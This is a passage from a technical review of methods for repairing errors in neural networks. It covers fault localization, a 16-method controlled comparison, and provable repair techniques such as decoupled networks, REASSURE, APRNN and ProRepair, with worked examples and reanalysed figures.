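Changing a few weights can often correct an error, but that doesn't show that those weights caused it. Changing one parameter is enough to fix any single misclassification. For example, SqueezeNet labels a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. Raising the last layer's bias for "fox squirrel" by enough, at least 4.6, would correct the label, but it would also relabel every other photograph whose "fox squirrel" score was behind the top score by less than that increase. Banerjee (2024) looks for the smallest set of changes that corrects one misclassified sample, limiting both how many parameters change and by how much. Even a very small set would show only that the answer is easy to change.

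To test Arachne more directly, Sohn and colleagues add random noise to one weight until at least 0.1% of the network's answers on the test set change, then check how highly Arachne ranks that weight. This can show whether the ranking finds a fault located in a single weight. They use artificial faults because nobody knows where natural ones are, so the test can't show whether natural faults are concentrated in the same way.

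Sun and colleagues tested whether the choice of units affects the repair. They compared the units CARE chose with an equal number chosen by gradients or at random, and with a search over all the weights. The table gives averages of their results for individual networks. Each cell shows the reduction in misbehaviour, with the change in accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

| Task | CARE | Gradients | Random | All weights |
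|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, six cases | 62% (−1.5) | 74% (−17.8) | 74% (−11.8) | 68% (−20.1) |
| Backdoors, three networks | 99% (+0.1) | 27% (−0.2) | 6% (−2.3) | 36% (−0.4) |
| ACAS Xu rules, three networks | 99.8% (0) | 36% (0) | 24% (0) | 74% (0) |

For backdoors and collision rules, CARE's choice of units did far better than a random one, which is good evidence that the choice matters for this kind of search. The gradient-based choice was much less reliable. On one ACAS Xu network, it removed less than 0.1% of the violations, compared with 99% for CARE.

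The fairness results are harder to interpret. Random units reduced unfairness more than CARE's did, but they also lowered accuracy much more. A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, so a large improvement in fairness can come from damage to the network. The settings also favoured CARE. On a credit-scoring network, Sun and colleagues gave accuracy little weight in the search because CARE kept it at 100% anyway. With the same setting, the other choices of units lowered accuracy by between 12 and 42 points.

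The comparison has other limits. For backdoors, the same test images were used to measure the search's progress and to compute the final score. The search over all weights had no more time than CARE's search and hadn't converged, so it might have matched CARE if run for longer. The comparison also didn't include tuning only the last layer. Even CARE's best results don't show that a failure comes from a few weights, because 10% of the units is a large share. A backdoor is also a single planted rule, so it may involve fewer weights than the varied mistakes of an ordinary classifier.

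Localization has the most trouble with varied mistakes. *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* reports that methods that localize and then adjust weights perform worse when they must fix several kinds of misclassification at once. Its method localizes and repairs each kind separately, then combines the patches according to how dangerous each mistake is, for example by prioritizing mistakes about pedestrians. This suggests that different errors depend on different weights, so a long list of errors may involve much of the network. In You and colleagues' comparison, methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network corrected more errors than those that change selected units.

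The case for localization is strongest when the repair uses a search. Differential evolution and particle swarms can only evaluate changes to the weights by trying new values, so they need a short list of weights to change. Fine-tuning doesn't need one, because backpropagation calculates the gradients of all the weights in a single backward pass. The reason to freeze weights during fine-tuning would have to be that it breaks fewer answers that were already correct. CARE's comparison doesn't test this, because every version of CARE in it used a particle swarm.

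## How much accuracy repairs cost in controlled comparisons

Researchers have tested most of their repair methods on data and networks they chose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. You et al. reran 16 methods under one set of rules and presented the results at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. They first checked that each method reproduced its original results, then applied it to five image classifiers, using its default settings where they could.

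| Dataset | Network | Layers | Categories | Accuracy before repair | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet5 | 8 | 10 | 97.90% | 5,000 |
| UTKFace (faces) | FaceNet | 11 | 2 | 90.33% | 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 42 | 10 | 86.22% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10S (CIFAR-10, partly without colour) | ResNet18 | 69 | 10 | 65.54% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 249 | 1,000 | 71.70% | 25,000 |

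The images for repair, validation and testing were separate, and each method ran three times on each network.

Six of the methods adjust the whole model: Apricot, editable training, FSGMix, DeepRepair, HUDD and HybridRepair. Two work at the level of layers: 3M-DNN, which searches for minimal changes with a verifier, and Fu and Li's REASSURE, which adds small patch networks. The other eight change selected units or weights. Five of these are Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover, I-REPAIR and the distributed repair method from the previous section. The other three are GenMuNN, which mutates weights at random and keeps the better variants, VERE, which uses verification techniques to choose what to change, and INNER, which trains selected units to respond to failing inputs as they do to normal ones.

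### The averages and what they leave out

| Methods that change | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate | Usable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% | 25 |
| Selected units | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% | 32 |
| Layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% | 6 |

The changes in accuracy are relative, so a fall from 80% to 79.2% counts as −1%. Even the most effective group left about 85% of the errors in place. Only 11 of the 63 results had a repair rate above 5% and no loss of accuracy, and 10 of those came from methods that adjust the whole model.

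These averages leave out 17 of the 80 combinations of sixteen methods and five networks. In ten of them, the method didn't suit the network or the dataset, and in two it failed. In the other five, the repair lowered accuracy by more than 10%, and You and colleagues marked the result as corrupted and gave no figures for it. All five were whole-model repairs, three of them by editable training. If the reported +0.17% is a plain average and each corrupted result had lost exactly 10%, including them would bring the average for whole-model methods to about −1.5%, the worst of the three groups. Leaving these cases out is reasonable when judging repairs that someone might release, since a developer would notice such a loss on validation images and discard the repaired network, but it makes the methods look more dependable than they are.

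The figures for layer repair come from only two methods. One of them, 3M-DNN, made no correct test answers wrong on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it also left accuracy unchanged, so it corrected no test errors. The low negative flip rate for these methods is therefore weak evidence that repairing a layer is safe.

Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. A plain average of the individual repair rates gives about 19.5% for whole-model methods, 7.2% for selected units and 4.9% for layers, and 12 results meet the test that 11 are reported to meet. For HybridRepair on CIFAR-10S, the printed negative flip rate is 34.27%, but that many new mistakes would have pushed accuracy below 35%. The printed accuracy is 65.10%, which together with the repair rate implies a negative flip rate of about 2.8%. These corrections don't change the order of the three groups.

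### One repair counted in images

A repair rate is a share of the old errors and a negative flip rate is a share of all test inputs, so the two can't be subtracted directly. In percentage points,

change in accuracy = repair rate × error rate before repair − negative flip rate

I-REPAIR broke more answers than it fixed on CIFAR-10. The original network classified 4,311 of 5,000 test images correctly (86.22%) and 689 incorrectly. The repair fixed about 135 of the 689 errors (a repair rate of 19.59%) but broke about 368 correct answers (a negative flip rate of 7.36% of all images). That leaves 4,311 + 135 − 368 = 4,078 correct answers, or 81.56%, which is one image more than the published accuracy of 81.54%. The close match confirms that the published repair rates are shares of the original errors, even though the printed formula defines them differently.

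I-REPAIR would have had to fix 53% of the errors to keep accuracy unchanged. The required share rises as networks become more accurate. LeNet5 made only 105 mistakes on its 5,000 test digits, so a repair that breaks 1% of all answers has to fix almost half of the mistakes to avoid lowering accuracy.

The same arithmetic turns other published results into approximate counts.

| Repair | Wrong before | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
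|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot, MNIST | 105 | 78 | 20 | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| INNER, MNIST | 105 | 23 | 89 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| I-REPAIR, CIFAR-10 | 689 | 135 | 368 | 86.2% | 81.5% |
| VERE, CIFAR-10 | 689 | 4 | 3 | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| HUDD, CIFAR-10S | 3,446 | 990 | 660 | 65.5% | 68.8% |
| Editable training, CIFAR-10S | 3,446 | 1,250 | 1,240 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| FSGMix, ImageNet | 7,075 | 920 | 880 | 71.7% | 71.9% |
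| Arachne, ImageNet | 7,075 | 24 | 28 | 71.7% | 71.7% |

Four of these repairs barely moved accuracy, but they changed very different numbers of answers. VERE changed about seven and editable training about 2,500. You et al. found that only FSGMix, GenMuNN and VERE never lowered accuracy, but GenMuNN fixed nothing on four of the five datasets and VERE worked on only one. FSGMix has the best claim of the three to repairing networks without lowering accuracy, although on CIFAR-10 it fixed only about two of the 689 errors.

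### Original claims under common rules

Henriksen and colleagues reported that I-REPAIR loses much less accuracy than competing methods, but in this comparison it severely reduced accuracy on four of the five networks. You and colleagues attribute this to aggressive gradient updates that overfit the repair set. I-REPAIR was meant for owners with very little data, so settings suited to that situation may not work well here.

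Arachne's repair rates ranged from 0.34% to 12.70%, far below the 61.3% that Sohn and colleagues reported. Most of that gap is probably because their figure covers only the kinds of errors the patch targeted, while the repair rates are calculated over every mistake in the test set.

Freezing most of the weights isn't enough by itself to protect old answers. I-REPAIR, which fine-tunes only selected weights, broke an average of 4.05% of all test answers, while DeepRepair and FSGMix, which fine-tune the whole network, broke 0.48% and about 0.9%. But DeepRepair and FSGMix also train on altered copies of the original training images, which act as replay, and I-REPAIR doesn't use the training set. Because the methods differ in both the weights they change and the data they train on, the comparison can't show how much protection each choice gives.

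INNER, which also trains its selected units, broke about 3.9% of answers on average. The other six methods that change selected units, most of which search for new values, broke about 0.7% but also fixed less. Across all the methods, a higher repair rate usually came with more broken answers, and no method was in the best statistical group on every measure.

### Robustness and fairness

Accuracy on ordinary images isn't the only thing a repair can damage. You and colleagues also attacked each network with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to cause a mistake. The attack success rate is the share of right answers that such an alteration turns wrong. (As with the repair rate, the printed formula divides by all test inputs, but the rates on ImageNet are above 80% and the network gets only about 72% of those images right.)

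On MNIST, Apricot cut the attack success rate by 70%, to 23%, and editable training cut it by 80%, to 16%. INNER raised it by 23%, so almost every attack succeeded. Apricot's benefit was nearly as large on CIFAR-10 but vanished on CIFAR-10S. You et al. recommend Apricot and editable training where robustness matters, but these two methods account for four of the five corrupted results.

The study measured fairness by how much the network's error patterns differed between two groups, which were people of different races in UTKFace and colour and greyscale photographs in CIFAR-10S. Most repairs changed this gap little. INNER reduced it by 34% on UTKFace and by 8% on CIFAR-10S, while 3M-DNN increased it by 44% on UTKFace. The original gap on UTKFace was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 44% increase added less than 0.01. A change this small, measured on 1,976 test images, is weak evidence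 for the study's advice to avoid layer-level repair wherever fairness matters.

Repairs that target unfairness seem to reduce accuracy more. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares three such methods under a broad definition of fairness, which also covers people who differ slightly in other respects. Their average accuracy losses were 2.12%, 2.90% and 5.03%. The paper's own method lost 2.90% and removed all the unfairness on the repair set. The method that lost 2.12% sometimes made the network less fair.

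### Larger networks

Apricot fixed about three quarters of the errors on LeNet5. On ResNet18 it fixed 2.62% of the errors and lowered accuracy by 0.66%, and on DenseNet121 it ruined the network. Arachne also had its lowest repair rate on DenseNet121. You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks better and that large ones, including language models, need new methods.

The evidence for a general decline is weaker than these examples suggest. Each dataset was paired with only one network, so the task changed whenever the network size did. The networks are also ranked by number of layers, which is a poor measure of size. DenseNet121 has the most layers, but its roughly 8 million weights are fewer than ResNet18's roughly 11 million. And FSGMix doesn't follow the trend, since it fixed 18% of the errors on MNIST, 0.3% on CIFAR-10, 1.7% on CIFAR-10S and about 13% on ImageNet.

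Running time is a clearer obstacle. Apricot trains 20 extra networks, which took almost 14 hours for LeNet5 and 227 hours for VGG16. FSGMix repaired VGG16 in 13 minutes but took 25 hours on DenseNet121, where I-REPAIR took 144 hours. 3M-DNN took less than a minute on each of the four smaller networks, but only because the researchers limited it to one part of each network to keep the verification manageable. It ran out of memory on DenseNet121.

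You and colleagues tested only image classifiers because the methods' inventors had used them, although Sohn and colleagues also applied Arachne to a network that judges the sentiment of text. None of the five networks was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A more important omission for anyone deciding whether to use any of these methods is plain fine-tuning on the repair images and the original training data. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of a method's success comes from its technique and how much from the extra labelled images in the repair set, which numbered between 1,976 and 25,000.

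### Combining the old and repaired networks

A developer who still has the original network can keep it and use both networks to decide each answer. This combines the networks' outputs, whereas interpolation blends their weights into one network. You et al. tried five ways of combining outputs, including soft and hard voting. Soft voting averages the two networks' predicted probabilities. Hard voting takes the most common label and, in a tie, follows the more confident network. With only two networks, every disagreement is a tie, so the more confident network decides.

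The other three methods first try to make the two networks' confidences comparable, since a network can be very confident and wrong. Two estimate a prediction's uncertainty by repeating it, one with noise added to the input and the other with some units switched off at random. The third, temperature scaling, divides each network's logits by a constant, chosen using labelled images so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. You et al. describe using it when test labels are available, but fitting the constant to the test set would make the result on that set look better than it should, so the labels ought to come from a validation set.

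Suppose a classifier has two categories, and a repair lowers the probability of a right answer from 0.60 to 0.45. The average of the two is 0.525, so soft voting restores the right answer. If the repair instead raises the probability of the right answer on a buggy input from 0.01 to 0.80, the average is 0.405, and soft voting restores the old mistake. With two categories, soft and hard voting always give the same label, because the average matches the label of whichever network is more confident. Both rules therefore preserve old answers best where the repair has left the network with low confidence, and they tend to undo repairs of confident errors.

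The researchers tested voting on five repaired networks, one for each dataset, and show the results for Apricot's repair of the face classifier. Combining the repaired classifier with the original reduced negative flips, unfairness and the success of attacks, while accuracy stayed fairly high. They report similar trends for the other four networks. They note that voting reduces the side effects of a bad repair but doesn't explain them. It also takes more computation, since every input has to go through two networks.

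Voting could also combine two different repairs. Apricot and HybridRepair fixed mostly different images, so combining them might fix more than either does alone, but You et al. leave this for future work.

### A repair that may not break anything

Nakagawa and colleagues at Fujitsu tried to meet a stricter requirement, which was to fix errors while keeping every correct answer in the class under repair. Their network sorted pictures of cars into seven categories, and Fujitsu had collected the 10,186 images for a security application. They ran three experiments, one on partly hidden cars and two on cars seen from the front or back. In the third, front and back views were rare during training and common later, as can happen when conditions change after release.

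Their repair method searches for new weight values that score well on

share of errors fixed + α × share of sampled right answers kept

plus terms for the loss. A larger α makes the search more cautious. A further option gives any candidate a score of zero if it breaks even one of the sampled answers. The researchers tried 66 combinations of settings by hand, with ten runs of each.

The repair for partly hidden cars kept overall accuracy but still broke some right answers. The researchers suggest it was harder because objects can hide a car in so many ways. For front and back views, they found settings that broke no right answers and raised accuracy slightly. After the change in conditions, the repairs again broke none and raised accuracy even less. Raising α from 4 to 6 reduced both broken answers and repairs. When the researchers required no new errors on the training or test images, the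 search typically fixed one error or none, and some settings left the weights almost unchanged.

Unexpectedly, doubling the sample of right answers from 500 to 1,000 led to more broken answers. Nakagawa and colleagues attribute this to the smaller penalty for each broken answer, which falls from 6/500 = 0.012 to 6/1,000 = 0.006 when α = 6. This explanation is incomplete, because a change that breaks 1% of right answers breaks about five of 500 or ten of 1,000, and the total penalty is 0.06 in both cases.

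These results may still be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the settings that broke the fewest answers on the test images, and some of the 66 settings could have done well there by luck. Their method also gives every repair equal weight, so the search favors errors that are easy to fix or have many similar cases. It may never fix a rare error that matters a great deal to the customer.

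### What practitioners want

Many of Fujitsu's customers aren't software experts and may expect a network repair to work like a software patch, which leaves everything else working. The car experiments suggest that a supplier can sometimes promise this for known images, though usually only if the repair fixes very little, and can't promise it for new images.

The practitioners who objected to inconsistent tests and neglected side effects spoke to You and Wang for *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (2025). Some also worried about whether a method would work on their own networks and how long it would take. The 17 missing combinations and the repairs lasting more than a hundred hours suggest that these concerns were justified. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), based on interviews with engineers about how they test, debug and repair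 networks, also starts from a gap between research and practice.

In *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn and Yang gave 18 practitioners a scenario about a failing vision model and asked how they would handle it. Their approaches varied greatly. All 16 methods in the comparison start from failures already found, so a team with no settled way of finding them can't simply add one of these methods to its routine.

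## Repairs guaranteed to fix the listed inputs

Fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to fix the inputs in the repair set. This matters less when the list is short, because anyone can check the repaired network's answer on each input. But if fine-tuning fails, that doesn't show whether a repair exists. Testing individual inputs also can't prove that the network meets a requirement about infinitely many inputs, such as every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy one. Provable repair methods address one or both of these problems. They differ in which sets of inputs they can cover and in how they affect all other inputs.

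### Separating the switches from the values

Sotoudeh and Thakur turn the repair of a single layer into a linear program, the problem of minimizing a linear expression while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Standard software finds the best solution or proves that none exists.

An ordinary network doesn't fit this form because of the coupling described earlier. Changing a hidden weight can switch units on or off, so the output at a fixed input doesn't follow a single straight line as that weight changes. Finding an exact repair for even one hidden layer is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

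A decoupled network avoids the difficulty by keeping two copies of the weights. The activation channel runs the original network and records which units are on. The value channel computes the output using that on/off pattern. The two copies are identical before the repair, so the decoupled network behaves exactly like the original. The repair changes only one layer of the value channel. This cannot switch any unit on or off, so the output at any given input is a linear function of that layer's weights. The first-order formula for the effect of a weight change, which is approximate in an ordinary network, is therefore exact here for changes of any size.

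The toy network from earlier sections, f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), is small enough to repair by hand. The goal is again to move its output at 0.5 from −0.5 to between −1 and −0.8, and its output at 1.5 from −1 to between −0.2 and 0. Let Δ₁ be the change in the first unit's weight, Δ₂ the change in the second unit's weight and Δ₃ the change in the second unit's bias. Only the first unit is on at 0.5, and both are on at 1.5, so the repaired outputs are

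f′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₁

f′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₁ + 1.5Δ₂ + Δ₃

The first requirement puts Δ₁ between 0.6 and 1. Choosing 0.6 lowers the output at 1.5 to −1.9, so the other two changes have to add at least 1.7. A larger Δ₁ would lower that output further, and they would have to add more. Each unit of Δ₂ adds 1.5 and each unit of Δ₃ adds 1, so the smallest change that adds 1.7 is Δ₂ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133 with Δ₃ = 0. The smallest total change is therefore about 1.733, and it gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

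Both outputs are at the edge of their permitted ranges. Minimal repairs tend to end up there, so anyone who wants a safety margin has to include it in the inequalities. Which repair is smallest also depends on how we measure size. If we minimize the largest single change instead of the total, the repair becomes Δ₁ = 0.6 and Δ₂ = Δ₃ = 0.68.

The solution works only in the decoupled network. In an ordinary network, raising the second unit's weight to 2.133 would make the unit switch on at about 0.47 instead of 1. The unit would then be on at 0.5, and the output there would be −0.73, outside the permitted range. In the decoupled network, the unit still switches on at 1, but the output jumps at that point from −1.6 to −0.47. Fu and Li object to this discontinuity. The second copy of the weights also doubles the size of the network.

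In a classifier, each repair image adds one inequality for each wrong category, requiring the correct category to score at least as high as the wrong one. With nine categories, 752 photographs give 6,016 inequalities. The method also works for smooth activation functions, because the value channel can replace each unit's curve with its tangent at the point set by the activation channel.

If the linear program has a solution, the decoupled network gives the required output on every listed input, with the smallest possible change to the chosen layer. If it has no solution, no change to that layer of the decoupled network would work, though a change to another layer might. These guarantees do not limit how a repair changes the answers on other inputs.

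### From points to lines and regions

The same approach can cover infinitely many inputs if the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. Within each linear region, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its extreme values over any flat-sided part of the region occur at the corners. Because a decoupled repair doesn't move the boundaries between regions, it is enough to impose the requirement at these corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points.

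Suppose the toy network's output should lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The program must include 1 twice, once for each side, because the two pieces may no longer meet there. The limit of −0.4 at 0.5 requires Δ₁ to be at least −0.2, and the limit of −0.8 just below 1 requires it to be at most −0.2, so Δ₁ must be −0.2. With no other changes, the outputs at the three points are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, and every output in between is also within the limits.

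The obstacle is the number of linear regions, which grows steeply with the dimension of the set. The tool that Sotoudeh and Thakur use to list the regions can handle a line of inputs to a large network or a plane of inputs to a medium-sized one, but not a five-dimensional set, even for a small network.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which replays old data. The first trains all the weights until the network gets every repair input right. The second trains one layer, penalizes changes to its weights, and stops when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the repair set begins to fall.

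For the difficult photographs, the table gives the drawdown in percentage points on about 500 ordinary validation images.

| Photographs in the repair set | Provable repair, best layer | Plain fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Plain fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 15.4 | 13.4 |

All of these repairs corrected the whole repair set, so they differ in how much damage they did. With 752 photographs, the network lost a net of about 27 correct answers after provable repair and about 67 or 77 after fine-tuning. Cautious fine-tuning did no damage but repaired almost nothing. On the full set, it changed accuracy on the difficult photographs from 18.6% to 18.2% or 19.4%.

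The comparison favours provable repair in one respect, because Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ten layers and reported the one with the lowest drawdown on the same validation images. Changing early layers could do much more harm. With 752 photographs, seven layers gave a repair, the attempt on one ran out of time, and two had no solution. Repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes, compared with 82 or 153 minutes for fine-tuning, but trying all ten layers in turn took more than four hours. Changing later layers consistently did less damage, so a developer could start with those.

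The results are different for the foggy digits. The original network gets 96.5% of clear digits right and 19.5% of foggy ones. Each item in the repair set is a line from a clear image to its foggy version, and every point on the line has to keep the same label. Fine-tuning used as many points sampled from these lines as there were key points. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Repair | 10 lines: generalization | 10 lines: drawdown | 100 lines: generalization | 100 lines: drawdown |
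|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable, layer 2 | 30.7 | 1.3 | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| Provable, layer 3 | 32.1 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 5.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 4.2 | 56.0 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 60.0 | 3.2 |

With 100 lines and the lower learning rate, fine-tuning's advantage in generalization was 14 points or more, and its drawdown was lower than that of provable repair of layer 3. Though Sotoudeh and Thakur call fine-tuning's advantage slight and say that it comes with higher drawdown, well-tuned fine-tuning was the better repair for most purposes, unless the guarantee along the lines mattered. With 10 lines, provable repair was better. With 50 lines and the higher learning rate, fine-tuning never recovered from a bad start and left the network's accuracy close to chance.

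Fine-tuning could also have come with a guarantee on this task. A developer could fine-tune the network, check it exactly along the lines, and try again if the check failed. Listing the linear regions along 100 lines took one second, and the same calculation can check any ReLU network along a line.

The aircraft task used one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has 13,350 weights and five inputs. The network violates a property that allows only two of its five advisories in a certain region. Since a linear program can't express "either of these two", Sotoudeh and Thakur required the repaired network to choose, at each key point, whichever allowed advisory the original network had scored higher. They repaired ten randomly chosen flat slices through the region, with more than 150,000 key points in total. Only the last layer had a solution, and the repair took 21 seconds. An earlier exact method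 had repaired only three points of such a network after several days.

| Repair of the aircraft network | Fixed, of 5,466 other violations | Broken, of 5,466 correct points |
|---|---|---|
| Provable, last layer | 5,176 | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 5,250 | 650 |
| Cautious fine-tuning, either of the last two layers | 5,466 | under 1% |

Plain fine-tuning did badly here even on its own repair set. The network got three of the sampled points wrong at the start and 181 wrong when the researchers stopped the run after 78 minutes. The cautious version came with no guarantee and left between 10 and 50 errors in the repair set. On other inputs it did about as well as provable repair, fixing more violations but breaking a few more correct answers.

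That guarantee covers every point on the ten slices, but a flat slice has no volume in a five-dimensional region, so an input chosen at random from the region would almost never lie on one. The property still failed outside the slices, where 290 violations remained.

### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li leave the original weights alone. Each patch network that REASSURE adds is active almost only on the linear region around the buggy input. The method builds it in three steps:

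1. Find the region, which is a set of inputs described by a list of linear inequalities.
2. Solve a linear program for a patch p(x), a linear function plus a constant, so that f(x) + p(x) satisfies the property throughout the region. Among the possible patches, take the one whose largest value in the region is smallest.
3. Build a support function g(x) that equals 1 in the region and drops quickly to 0 outside it, and use it to switch the patch off.

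The support function uses a ramp for each inequality, s(t) = ReLU(γt + 1) − ReLU(γt), where t is zero or more when the inequality holds. The ramp is then 1, and it falls to 0 once the inequality fails by 1/γ. A larger slope γ therefore gives a sharper edge. Adding up the ramps for n inequalities gives g(x) = ReLU(sum − n + 1), which is 1 only if all of them hold. The repaired network is

f(x) + ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

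where K is at least as large as p(x) ever gets in either direction. When g is 1, the last two terms combine to p(x). When g is 0, both are zero.

In Fu and Li's worked example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output should lie between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. The output leaves the allowed range only where both ReLUs are active. In that region f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 3. The patch they print, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7, but it also lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4), a corner of the same region, from 0 to −0.3, which is below the lower limit. Subtracting a third of 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 instead keeps the output in the region between 0 and 2, and its largest change is 1, the same as the printed patch's.

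With this corrected patch and K = 1, the output at (0.95, 0), just outside the region, falls from 1.9 to 1.78 when γ = 10 and stays at 1.9 when γ = 100.

When two faulty regions share a border, adding both patches would correct the shared points twice. REASSURE instead applies the first patch to both regions, then adds the difference between the two patches to the second region only.

By the theorem on side effects, if the slope is steep enough, every linear region that doesn't touch the patched one keeps exactly its old outputs, and every neighbouring region that satisfied the property throughout still satisfies it. Fu and Li prove that such a slope exists but leave finding a lower limit for γ to future work, so a developer who picks a value can't tell from the theorem whether it is large enough.

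The second part also protects less in a classifier than it appears to. It concerns one property, such as "the label is fox squirrel", and the correct label may be different on the other side of the border. The repaired network is continuous, so if it clearly favours "fox squirrel" at the border, it also does so slightly beyond it. If the correct label there is different, some correct answers in a thin strip will become wrong. A steeper slope makes the strip thinner but can't remove it.

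The measured damage was very small. On a collision-avoidance network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty linear regions, and accuracy went from 97.9% to 97.8%. A decoupled repair of the same regions lowered it to 85.6%. On handwritten digits, Fu and Li took the buggy inputs from the test set and measured accuracy on that same set:

| Test errors repaired | REASSURE | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Decoupled network |
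|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 98.7% | 67.0% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 81.9% | 96.1% |

REASSURE's gain of one point matches the 100 repaired images out of 10,000, so it is no evidence that similar errors were fixed.

Patches become impractical when the input has many dimensions. For a version of AlexNet with 60 million parameters, patches that take the pixels as input would have added about 500 million parameters. Fu and Li instead used patches that take a hidden layer's features as input, which added about 500,000. These patches are local in the hidden layer's features rather than in the pixels, so a patch can also affect a very different image with similar features. After 50 repairs, accuracy had fallen from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% for the decoupled network and 66.9% for fine-tuning.

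### Keeping the original architecture

A decoupled network needs a second set of weights, and REASSURE adds new parts with every repair. Architecture-preserving repair instead produces an ordinary network of the same shape as the original. Tao and colleagues published the best-known method, APRNN, in 2023. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes APRNN and tests it against a new method, so the unfavourable results below come from researchers with a competing method.

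The linear program stays valid if added constraints prevent the units from switching on or off. In the toy network, these constraints are inequalities that keep the second unit off at 0.5 and on at 1.5. The smallest solution is then Δ₁ = 0.6, Δ₂ = 1.2 and Δ₃ = −0.1. The total change rises from 1.733 to 1.9, but the result, −ReLU(1.6x) + ReLU(2.2x − 1.1), is an ordinary continuous network that gives −0.8 at 0.5 and −0.2 at 1.5.

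To repair a box of inputs, APRNN changes a few of the final layers and requires the same on/off pattern of neurons at every corner of the box. The network is then linear over the box, so correct outputs at the corners guarantee correct outputs inside. But a box with 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners, and repairing one such box took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory. On a digit classifier, repairing boxes with fewer than 10 dimensions lowered accuracy by at most 1.28 points, while repairing those with 16 lowered it by up to 20.

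If the program has no solution, a repair that switches some units could still exist, because the program allows only repairs that keep the pattern fixed. As with the decoupled network, the guarantee applies only to the listed points and boxes.

### Fine-tuning towards a safe set of features

Ma and colleagues return to gradient training. Their method, ProRepair, splits the network into early layers, which turn an input into a list of features, and final layers, which turn the features into an answer. It trains only the early layers.

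The set of all features that lead to the right answer, called its preimage, is too complicated to compute, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it. It starts with a box around the buggy input's current features and uses a verifier to calculate a guaranteed lower limit on the right answer's lead over each rival anywhere in the box. If any limit is negative, it moves the centre to the point in the box where the violation, estimated from the limits, is smallest, and repeats. Once the whole box is safe, ProRepair trains the early layers with Adam to bring the buggy input's features to the centre.

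The method stops when the network's output is correct for every listed input, and reports failure if it runs out of steps. For a list of points, this is the same guarantee a developer gets from plain fine-tuning with a check at the end. The improvement comes from the training target, since aiming at the centre of a safe box fixed more unseen errors than aiming at a single point found by gradient descent.

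Ma and colleagues repaired a digit classifier for 15 kinds of corruption in turn, using 100 corrupted images each time. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 s |
| Decoupled network | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 s |
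| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 s |

Ma and colleagues compare REASSURE to a lookup table. It did no damage but barely generalized, because in a space of 784 pixels, another corrupted digit almost never falls in the same linear region as a repaired one.

ProRepair also works on larger networks. Ma and colleagues used it to repair backdoors in 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack, including ResNet18 on four datasets. Each repair used 50 poisoned images, took at most 2.3 seconds and fixed all 50. The repaired networks also correctly labeled an average of 73% of other poisoned images, compared with 12% or less for the original networks, but their ordinary accuracy fell by 1.9 points. I-REPAIR was given additional clean data, and the number of images it fixed ranged from none to all 50.

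For regions, the verifier does more of the work:

1. Use the verifier's limits to estimate where in the region the network breaks the property most badly, and run the network there to confirm the violation.
2. Repair the confirmed counterexamples as a list of points.
3. Try to prove the property for the whole region. If the proof fails, cut the region in half along the input that combines a wide range with a strong influence on the output, and repeat for the pieces.

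ProRepair returns a repaired network only when the verifier has proved the property for every piece, and it stops without one after about 10,000 pieces. Stopping without one doesn't show that no repair exists, because a verifier that uses rough limits may fail to prove a true property.

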